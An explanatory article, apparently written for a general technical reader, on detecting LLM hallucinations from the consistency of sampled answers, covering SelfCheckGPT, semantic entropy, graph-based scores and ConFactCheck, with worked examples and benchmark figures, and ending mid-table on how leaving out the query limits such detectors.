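# Detecting hallucinations from the consistency of sampled responses, and the cost of ignoring the query

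## What is a hallucination detector asked to do, and what may it look at?

Hallucination detection means deciding whether a response from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, contains false or unsupported content presented as fact. A detector takes the response, usually with some further evidence, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. One family of detectors gets its evidence by asking the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of hallucination. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, is the best-known example. Most of these detectors compare the answers only with one another, not with the question. In 2025, Urlana and colleagues argued that leaving out the question reduces accuracy and introduced HalluCounter, which compares the answers with the question as well.

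Undetected hallucinations cause harm. In September 2025 a California appeals court, in Noland v. Land of the Free, fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the writing and filed the result without reading it through. Invented quotations look just like real ones, so a busy reader has no cue to check them.

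### Three ways for a response to fail

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as output that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or without external support. The fluency makes these errors harder to spot than those of older language models, which often produced plain nonsense when they went wrong. It also matters whether the output is presented as fact. A short story about a trip to Mars is fiction, so it doesn't need a detector.

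A response can fail by being false, as when a model asked for the capital of Saudi Arabia answers Jeddah instead of Riyadh. It can also contradict a source that the user supplied, as when a passage names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the model answers Charles Dickens. Finally, it can fail to address the query. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a user asks for an Arabic translation of a sentence about plastic pollution, and the model replies in English that plastic is commonly found in the ocean, which is true but isn't a translation.

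Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that a statement can also be correct about the world but unsupported by the supplied text, or faithful to a text that is itself wrong. For example, a model may correctly name Austen and then add that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Even if the date is right, a test of faithfulness to the source will count the addition as an error if the source gives no date.

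Whether a true reply to the wrong question counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes F(q) for the set of acceptable responses to a query q, and calls any response outside that set a hallucination. On this definition, the English sentence about plastic is a hallucination because it ignores the instruction. The more common definition covers only false or unsupported content, so an irrelevant truth is a different kind of failure. The formal definition makes it clearer that correctness depends on both the query and the response, so "Riyadh" can be right for one question and wrong for another. A detector that never reads q cannot test whether a response is in F(q), and has to rely on some other property that tends to accompany correctness.

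The definition is also too strict if taken literally. Li and colleagues concede that it would count a correct answer as a hallucination if its wording differed from every acceptable answer on the list. They also count as hallucinations some true statements that the model reached by bad reasoning or without support in its training data, and no detector that works from the text alone could identify those.

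Query-response alignment is the degree to which a response addresses its query, whether or not the response is true. (The term is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values.) Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that is asked who first travelled to Mars and answers that Sarah Collins did in 2022. The answer is well aligned because it names a person, as the question requires, but it is false because nobody has travelled to Mars. Poor alignment is a reason for suspicion, but good alignment alone is little evidence that a response is true.

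### What "reference-free" rules out

A reference-free detector judges a response without access to a correct answer, a source document or an external database. It therefore cannot tell whether the response contradicts a source, and it must infer falsehood from signs that the model is guessing.

The query is not a reference in this sense, and whoever runs the detector already has it, because getting a response requires a query. Leaving it out of the comparison is a design choice, not a requirement of reference-free detection.

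Testing such a detector still requires reference answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the reference answers to label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention (a refusal to answer). The benchmark then drops the abstentions and compares the detectors' scores with the remaining labels. Each label covers a whole response, the most widely studied arrangement, though other researchers label single sentences, claims or entities.

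Detectors also differ in how much of the model they can look at:

| Access | What the detector can use | Example of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's text | Disagreement among several answers, or the model's own statement of its confidence |
| Grey-box | The text and the probabilities the model gave to it | Low probability for the words of the answer |
| White-box | The text, the probabilities and the model's internal activations | Patterns in the numbers that the model's layers compute while it writes |

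The access a detector needs determines which models a user can apply it to. Black-box methods suit models that a company offers only over the internet, where customers can send queries but cannot inspect the model's internals. White-box methods suit models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download.

### Drawing several answers from one model

A language model generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the query and the tokens before it. Running the process again from the same query can produce a different response. Researchers call responses drawn this way samples.

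A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, the samples come out nearly identical, and a detector that looks for disagreement has nothing to measure. If the temperature is too high, answers begin to differ even where the model gives one of them a high probability.

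Much of the research on detection assumes that users can choose this setting, but users of many leading commercial models no longer can. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces, still describes nearly everything a grey-box detector could need. A developer may set a temperature from 0 to 2, request up to 128 responses at once, and obtain each output token's log probability along with up to 20 likely alternatives. But support varies by model. Under OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and probability settings unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, two of the cheaper models, but not with GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

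Anthropic has similar restrictions. According to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, any temperature below 1 produces an error on Claude 4.7 and later models, and the service lowers any value above 1 to 1, so 1 is the only usable setting on those models. The compatibility layer, which lets developers reach Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, also ignores requests for token probabilities and returns one response per request. The temperature restriction extends beyond the largest models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that temperature settings can produce errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for fast, high-volume work released in October 2026.

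Access to Google's models is more mixed. Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese-language guide to configuring Gemini models, lists temperature and the number of candidate responses among the settings that the latest general-use models do not support. But Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that developers could get token probabilities for Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, so grey-box detection has been possible for at least some Gemini models.

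In practice, a customer of GPT-6 Astra or a recent Claude model has close to pure black-box access. The customer can still send the same query five or ten times, paying for each response, but cannot adjust the temperature to control how much the responses vary. A detector tuned on samples drawn at one temperature may behave differently at the temperature the company has fixed, and the customer cannot change the setting to find out.

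### Comparing two texts

Once a detector has several answers, it needs a way to tell whether they agree. Matching words works poorly. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "It was 1932 when traffic first crossed" agree but share little except the year, while "The bridge opened in 1952" contradicts the first answer but differs from it by only one digit. Many detectors instead use natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. If the premise is "The bridge opened in 1932", the hypothesis "The bridge opened before 1940" is labelled entailment because it must be true if the premise is. "The bridge opened in 1952" is labelled contradiction, and "The bridge is made of steel" is labelled neutral because the premise doesn't determine whether it is true.

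An NLI model usually returns a probability for each of the three labels, which a detector can use directly. The order of the two texts matters. "The bridge opened in 1932" entails "The bridge opened before 1940", but not the reverse, so a careful comparison runs the model in both directions. The labels also presuppose that both texts make a claim. Since a question doesn't make one, it is less obvious what it would mean for a question to entail or contradict its answer.

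### Scoring the detector

Most detectors give each response a score, with higher scores for more suspect responses, and someone must choose the threshold above which a response is flagged. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are hallucinations. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct responses that the detector does not flag.

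All four depend on the threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers every threshold. It summarises how precise the detector stays as the threshold is lowered to catch more hallucinations, and its chance level is the share of hallucinations in the data.

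A detector can rank responses well and still earn a poor F1. Here are eight made-up responses, with the verdicts that two different thresholds produce from the same scores:

| Response | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallucination | 0.55 | Flagged | Flagged |
| 2 | Hallucination | 0.44 | Passed | Flagged |
| 3 | Hallucination | 0.38 | Passed | Flagged |
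| 4 | Correct | 0.33 | Passed | Flagged |
| 5 | Hallucination | 0.30 | Passed | Flagged |
| 6 | Correct | 0.20 | Passed | Passed |
| 7 | Correct | 0.12 | Passed | Passed |
| 8 | Correct | 0.05 | Passed | Passed |

The hallucinations and correct answers form 16 pairs, and the scores rank 15 of them correctly; only responses 4 and 5 are in the wrong order. The AUC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94. With the threshold at 0.50, however, the detector catches only one of the four hallucinations, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25, an F1 of 0.40 and a balanced accuracy of 0.63. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises F1 to 0.89 and balanced accuracy to 0.88, although the detector is no better at telling hallucinations from correct answers.

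An F1 score also means little unless we know how common hallucinations were in the data. A rule that flags every response would score 0.67 on this table, beating the detector at its worse threshold, and 0.89 on a dataset where 80% of responses are hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 in both cases.

Belikova and Rykov treat the conversion of scores into verdicts as part of what a benchmark measures, so a published number depends on both the detector and the test. Li and colleagues use AUC as the main measure in OpenHalDet, which lets them compare detectors without choosing a threshold. But someone deciding whether to show an answer to a customer must still choose one, and choosing it well usually requires a set of responses that people have checked against the truth, even when the detector itself is reference-free.

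## How does agreement among sampled answers reveal a hallucination?

When a fact appears often in a model's training data, the model usually gives it a high probability, and the samples repeat it. When the model has little information, it spreads its probability over many plausible continuations, and the samples differ. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", no profession is much more likely than the others, and whichever one is sampled is probably wrong for the John Smith the user had in mind.

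Someone who can see the model's probabilities can measure its uncertainty from a single response, but someone who sees only text has to estimate it by sampling more answers and checking whether the same details recur. Either way, the evidence of a hallucination is indirect. Disagreement among the answers suggests that the model is guessing, and guesses are often false, but a falsehood that the model has learned firmly will appear as consistently as a fact.

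### Checking a sentence against other samples

SelfCheckGPT splits the response the user would see into sentences. It then sends the same query to the same model N more times, with randomness switched on, and scores each sentence by how poorly the N samples support it. A score near 0 means the samples support the sentence. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of computing the score.

The BERTScore variant measures how similar two sentences are by using a small language model to turn each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. In each sample, it finds the sentence most similar to the one being tested. It then averages these similarities across the samples and subtracts the average from 1. One weakness is that two sentences differing only in a date can score as very similar.

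In the question-answering variant, one program writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A second program answers each question using the original response, then again using each sample. The score rises with the number of samples that lead to a different answer, though samples that don't contain an answer count for less.

The n-gram variant builds a simple statistical model by counting words in the samples and the original response, then uses it to find the probability of each word in the sentence. The most successful form considers single words and scores the sentence by its rarest one, so a surname that appears once in 21 texts counts heavily against that sentence.

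The NLI variant takes a sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. An NLI model produces a raw score for each of its three labels. Writing e for the raw score of entailment and c for that of contradiction, SelfCheckGPT computes

P(contradict) = exp(c) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

for each sample, and the sentence's score is the average of this quantity over all N samples.

The prompt variant gives a sample to a large language model as context, together with the sentence, and asks whether the context supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as x = 0, "No" as x = 1 and anything else as x = 0.5. The score is again an average:

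score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Ellen Marsh, an invented engineer, and the response includes the sentence "Marsh was born in Leeds in 1911". Here are made-up results for five samples:

| What the sample contains | NLI variant | Reply to the prompt | Prompt variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Leeds in 1911 | 0.02 | Yes | 0 |
| Born in York in 1908 | 0.98 | No | 1 |
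| Grew up in Leeds | 0.40 | No | 1 |
| Born in Leeds in 1914 | 0.97 | No | 1 |
| Nothing about her early life | 0.73 | No | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.62** | | **0.80** |

The bottom sample neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. Suppose the NLI model's raw scores were 4 for neutral, −2 for entailment and −1 for contradiction. Over all three labels, neutral would have a probability of 99% and contradiction less than 1%. But SelfCheckGPT's formula discards the neutral label before computing probabilities, so contradiction rises to 73% because its raw score is slightly higher than entailment's, even though both labels had almost no probability when neutral was included.

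Other detectors differ in how they score a sample that doesn't mention the claim. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes a software toolkit whose "non-contradiction" score keeps all three labels and averages the two directions of comparison. It would count such a sample as agreement, as long as the reverse comparison also came out neutral. Depending on the detector, the same sample adds 0.73, 1 or roughly 0 to the sentence's hallucination score. This choice could change many scores in long biographies, where samples often leave out true details for lack of room.

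The two formulas use only the sentence and the samples. None of SelfCheckGPT's five variants uses the query directly; it affects the result only by shaping the texts the model writes. Even the question-answering variant generates its questions from the response, and it never tests whether the response answers what the user asked.

### The test on GPT-3 biographies

No standard collection of real hallucinations existed, so Manakul and colleagues made one. They picked 238 subjects from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, to avoid very obscure people. For each subject, OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, released in 2022) wrote a Wikipedia-style passage at temperature 0 and then 20 samples at temperature 1.

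Of the 1,908 sentences in the passages, human annotators marked 516 (27%) as accurate, 631 (33%) as having minor inaccuracies and 761 (40%) as having major ones. A "minor" label meant that the sentence was on topic but contained something false, and a "major" label meant that it was entirely hallucinated and unrelated to the topic. The annotators were therefore judging relevance as well as accuracy, although SelfCheckGPT has no direct way to measure relevance. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and when they disagreed, the sentence got the harsher label. On whether a sentence was accurate or inaccurate, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

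The main test merged both kinds of inaccuracy into one non-factual class. A harder test asked the detectors to find major inaccuracies only, after leaving out passages that were fabricated from start to finish. Manakul and colleagues also averaged the scores over each passage and correlated them with the human ratings. All figures here are multiplied by 100:

| Method | AUC-PR, non-factual sentences | AUC-PR, harder test | Correlation with human ratings |
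|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 | – |
| Grey-box: least likely token | 87.51 | 35.88 | 57.83 |
| Grey-box: average token | 83.21 | 38.89 | 57.04 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 61.07 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single words | 85.63 | 41.04 | 64.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 74.14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 78.32 |

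Chance level was 72.96 because 73% of the sentences were non-factual, so the prompt variant's score of 93.42 is less remarkable than it looks. It covered about three-quarters of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while the best grey-box method covered a little over half. On the harder test, the prompt variant covered only a third of that distance.

On the main test, the variants that used BERTScore, question answering and word counts all did worse than using the probability of the least likely token in the sentence. The two variants that did better both checked whether a sample supports or contradicts the sentence, so the quality of the comparison seems to matter at least as much as having the samples.

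A few samples gave most of the benefit. When ChatGPT was the judge, using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the prompt variant's correlation with the human ratings only from 78.32 to 76.47. When GPT-3 judged its own passages, also with 4 samples, the correlation was 73.11. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the sentence-sample pairs.

Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The prompt variant's score on the main test rose only slightly, to 93.59, which suggests that the model's own samples were nearly as useful as the real article for finding errors of any kind. On the harder test, though, the real article raised the score from 53.19 to 65.26.

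These results come from a single 2022 model, which wrote mostly about people and got nearly three in four sentences wrong. The occasional errors of a much more accurate model may be harder to detect. The method is still in use, and *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) includes the prompt variant among its detectors, with 25 samples for each prompt.

### Counting meanings with semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT tests one response against the others. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a whole set of answers spreads. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is the sum of each outcome's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats.

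Entropy exaggerates a model's uncertainty when it is computed over exact wording. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy of these three strings is 0.94 nats. The first two mean the same thing, and merging them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

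Software can merge the sampled answers automatically by comparing each one in turn with a member of every existing cluster. If the two answers entail each other, the new one joins that cluster, and if it matches none, it starts its own. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgments by hand and found that the NLI model was right on 92.7% for one dataset and 95.5% for another.

The original version then adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each cluster, so it needs grey-box access. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a discrete version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*). This version needs only the text of the answers, because it uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster as that cluster's probability.

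Suppose a model answers ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1952, in whatever wording. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. Bouchard and Chauhan turn the result into a confidence score by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1, which gives 0.61 here.

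Ten samples give only a coarse estimate of uncertainty. The smallest entropy above 0 is 0.33 nats, which occurs when nine answers agree and one differs. If a model gives one answer with 95% probability and a rival answer with 5%, the rival will be absent from all ten samples about 60% of the time, and the detector will then report zero uncertainty.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on OPT, a family of openly available models, in sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They counted an answer as correct if it shared enough of its wording, in order, with the reference answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest model's ten answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when it got the question right and 3.89 when it got it wrong. On CoQA, where the model can consult a passage, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared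 with 0.79 and 0.66 for counting the distinct meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues make a narrower claim in their *Nature* paper than its title suggests. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar said the method would not catch consistent mistakes.

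The main experiment covered six open models and five sets of questions, including biomedical ones and school mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the supporting passages that some of the datasets provide, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. GPT-4 labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wording, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The discrete version of semantic entropy, which doesn't need the model's probabilities, performed about as well as the full one.

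The figure of 0.790 probably understates how well semantic entropy finds confabulations, because the labels included every wrong answer, even consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect. But 0.790 is the relevant figure for a user who wants to know whether an answer is false. It may not hold on other data. *BEACON* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, reports 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT on its own benchmark.

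Temperature seems to have mattered more in the earlier study, by Kuhn and colleagues, who got their best results at 0.5, a compromise between accuracy and variety. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. This helps customers of recent Claude models, who cannot set the temperature to anything but 1.

Clustering can also go wrong when answers differ in detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software put the answers in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

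Long responses are harder to compare, because a resampled biography may cover a person's family where the original covered their career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the six questions. This score detected false claims better than both of the simpler methods they compared it with.

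GPT-4 often declined to answer these questions, so the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". Without this rule, repeated refusals could have counted as agreement and made the model look more certain than it was.

### What the question does in the equivalence test

Unlike SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy uses the query when comparing answers. Kuhn and colleagues require two answers to mean the same thing in context, because a short answer often means little without its question. For example, "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it is a reply to "What is the capital of France?", but not on its own. They therefore attach the question to both answers before using an NLI model to check whether each entails the other. For their main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead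 of an NLI model. They gave it the question, followed by two possible answers, and asked whether one entails the other.

The methods in both papers compare two answers with each other, and neither scores an answer against the question. Suppose someone asks when the bridge opened and the model replies "It is a steel bridge" and then "The bridge is made of steel". The two replies entail each other whether or not the question is prepended to them, so they belong in the same cluster. Ten replies like these would have a semantic entropy of 0, the same as ten replies with the correct year.

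Semantic entropy uses the query to interpret each answer, but does not check whether the answer addresses the query.

Some adaptations of semantic entropy leave out the query. *Reliability Scales Inversely* applies the method to single claims by sorting 25 resampled texts according to whether each entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the claim, then taking the entropy of the three groups. Each comparison includes only the resampled text and the claim. If all 25 texts contradict the claim, they form a single group and the entropy is 0, the same as if they all entailed it.

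### Degrees of agreement

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers match, even when they agree only in part. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) give the example of asking which city Zeus was the patron god of, where "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. They instead treat the answers as points in a network and weight the link between each pair by the probability that one entails the other, averaged over both directions. Like Kuhn and colleagues, they put the question beside both answers when they run the NLI model.

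The simplest score from the network is an answer's degree, which is the sum of the strengths of its links, including a link of strength 1 to itself, divided by the number of answers. In the bridge example, with links of 1 inside a cluster and 0 between clusters, each answer of 1932 gets 0.6, each answer of 1934 gets 0.3 and the lone 1952 gets 0.1. Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish between these answers, because it is 0.90 for the question whichever one the user sees. Lin and colleagues call a score for the whole question "uncertainty" and a score for one answer "confidence". They found that confidence was generally better at predicting whether an individual answer was correct.

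Another score estimates the number of distinct meanings without insisting on a whole number. Put the link strengths in a matrix W and the answers' total link strengths on the diagonal of a matrix D. The normalised graph Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. A theorem about such matrices states that the number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of separate groups in the network. Lin and colleagues define uncertainty as the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. For the bridge example, with its all-or-nothing links, the sum is exactly 3. For two answers joined by a link of strength s, it works out as 1 + (1 − s)/(1 + s), which is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they are unrelated and 1.33 if s is 0.5. "Olympia" and "Greece" could thus count as one and a third meanings. A related score, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of L as coordinates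 for the answers and measures how far each lies from the centre.

Lin and colleagues tested these scores with 20 samples per question, four models and three datasets. They measured the accuracy of the answers that remained after the most suspect ones were rejected, averaged over all rejection rates. For the first LLaMA model on TriviaQA, rejecting questions at random gave 61.2%, and perfect knowledge of which to reject would have given 87.0%. Degree reached 85.3%, ahead of 79.2% for the original semantic entropy, even though the latter used token probabilities. Keeping only the half of the questions with the best scores raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. On the same questions with Llama 2, however, semantic entropy led by 94.0% to 93.1%. Three samples were enough for a large improvement over no rejection.

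The choice among the three network scores mattered less than the choice of similarity measure. Linking answers by entailment worked better than linking them by the absence of contradiction, and one example helps explain why. When a model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, its ten answers included "a large flock of birds", "There's no cure" and the fragment "because they were". Such answers neither contradict nor entail one another, so a score based only on contradiction gives low uncertainty, while a score based on entailment correctly gives high uncertainty. In this case, the neutral relation, which SelfCheckGPT discards, was the best sign that the answers were worthless.

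Researchers have since added more scores of this kind. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares several, including Kernel Language Entropy and LUQ. Kernel Language Entropy spreads similarity through the network of responses as heat would spread, then takes the entropy of the result. LUQ, designed for long texts, averages the entailment probabilities between pairs. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) computes semantic entropy and several network scores from the same 20 responses and combines them into one confidence score, reasoning that anyone who has computed one of these scores might as well compute the others.

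### Asking again in a different way

Drawing ten or twenty full responses takes a lot of compute. Two refinements from 2025 are meant to get similar evidence from fewer model calls by replacing repeated sampling with a more targeted second request.

In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) ask the model the same question a second time, but begin its answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be" and let it continue. If the answer changes, they treat the original as suspect. Because this method uses the opening phrase to vary the answer, where others use random sampling, the original answer can be generated at temperature 0.

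The study tested text-davinci-003, the same 2022 model that wrote the SelfCheckGPT biographies, on about 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. When the phrase was added, the model kept its original answer 83% to 90% of the time if that answer was correct, depending on the phrase and the dataset, and 33% to 48% of the time if it was wrong. Expressions of doubt and of certainty had similar effects, so the model was apparently not responding to the stated level of confidence as a person might. Even after "It must be", the model sometimes admitted that it didn't know. For example, when asked for the profession of an unnamed elder brother, it first answered "Lawyer", but with "It must be" added, it continued that the question was impossible to answer without more information.

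The detector uses an NLI model to compare the two answers, each preceded by the question. Its score is the model's raw value for contradiction minus its raw value for entailment. With the best phrase for each dataset, the detector's AUC was 0.746 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.741 on NQ-Open, whose questions are real Google searches. The NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT, with eight samples, reached 0.730 and 0.681 on the same datasets.

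That comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because it uses the best phrase for each dataset. "It must be" scored highest on HotpotQA, while "I am not sure but it could be" scored highest on NQ-Open and fell just short of SelfCheckGPT on HotpotQA, at 0.727. Choosing "It must be" in advance would still have beaten SelfCheckGPT on both datasets, with 0.746 on HotpotQA and 0.723 on NQ-Open. For this old model and these short questions, one extra answer therefore detected hallucinations at least as well as eight random samples.

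*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, a method that checks a response by asking questions about its details. It picks out key facts, such as names and dates, and a small language model writes a question for each. The model under test, or another one, answers these questions at low temperature, and GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each answer matches the original fact. In the paper's example, a model responds that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked directly for the years, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the mismatch shows which part of the original sentence is wrong.

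Facts that pass go through a second check, which looks at the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens when the model regenerated the fact. If a statistical test cannot tell these probabilities apart from an even spread, ConFactCheck counts the fact as hallucinated after all. The full method therefore needs grey-box access, and only the matching step is black-box. Here are the AUC-PR scores for both, beside those of SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant with 20 samples:

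| Dataset | Model | SelfCheckGPT, prompt | ConFactCheck, matching only | ConFactCheck, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| NQ-Open | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| WebQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| WikiBio | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | – | 0.86 |
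| WikiBio | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | – | 0.85 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ConFactCheck is more accurate than existing methods that work under similar conditions, but their results against SelfCheckGPT are more even. The full method scores higher in three of the eight comparisons, ties in one and scores lower in four, including both on the GPT-3 biographies. The matching step alone scores higher in only one of six. The gain in efficiency is clearer, since ConFactCheck made an average of 3.8 calls to the model on NQ-Open, while SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples. Choosing the facts carefully also seems to matter less than asking again at all, because picking random words instead of names and dates changed the scores by no more than 0.02.

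ConFactCheck generates its questions from the response, so it too never compares the response with what the user asked. A response can answer the user's question correctly and still contain a false claim, as in one of the errors that Gupta and colleagues report. A HotpotQA question asks which office building for White House staff was once known as the State, War, and Navy Building. The model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was constructed in 1952, when construction ran from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the response because of the date. The benchmark counted this as a mistake by the detector because its label depended only on whether the response gave the right answer to the question. If a hallucination is any false content presented as fact, the label was wrong.

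## What information is lost when the query is left out?

Most consistency-based detectors compute a score f(R), where R stands for the sampled responses R₁, …, R_k and f measures how well they agree. Since the query isn't an input to f, two queries that produce the same responses must get the same score.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, computes even semantic entropy from the responses alone. Kuhn and colleagues include the question with each answer, but this makes no difference when all the answers are identical.

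Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025) write in *HalluCounter* that their experiments prove that agreement among responses is not enough to detect hallucinations. Part of that conclusion follows without experiments from the fact that f does not depend on the query, but that fact alone doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by leaving the query out.

### The best detector with and without the query

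Let H be 1 if a response is a hallucination and 0 if it isn't. Imagine an ideal detector that knows the exact probability of H = 1 given everything it can see. If it sees only the responses, that probability is p(R). If it also sees the query q, the probability is p(q, R). The two are related by

p(R) = Σ P(q | R) × p(q, R)

where the sum runs over all the queries that could have produced R. In other words, the detector without the query has to work with an average.

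A detector minimizes its error rate by flagging a response when p, the probability that it is a hallucination, is above one half. It is then wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Using the query can't raise this minimum error rate, because a detector can always ignore the query. It lowers the rate only if it changes the verdict, meaning that the same responses are probably a hallucination for one query and probably correct for another. AUC is slightly more sensitive, because it can improve whenever the query changes the probability, say from 0.6 to 0.9, even if the verdict stays the same.

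Here are three sets of five made-up samples, each paired with two queries:

| Five samples | Query | Do they agree? | Do they fit the query? | Are they correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "Ulm" | Where was Einstein born? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All "Ulm" | When was Einstein born? | Yes | No | No |
| All "Canberra" | What is the capital of Australia? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All "Canberra" | What is the largest city in Australia? | Yes | Yes | No |
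| 2, 5, 7, 11, 13 | Name a prime number below 20. | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 5, 7, 11, 13 | What is the atomic number of carbon? | No | Yes | No |

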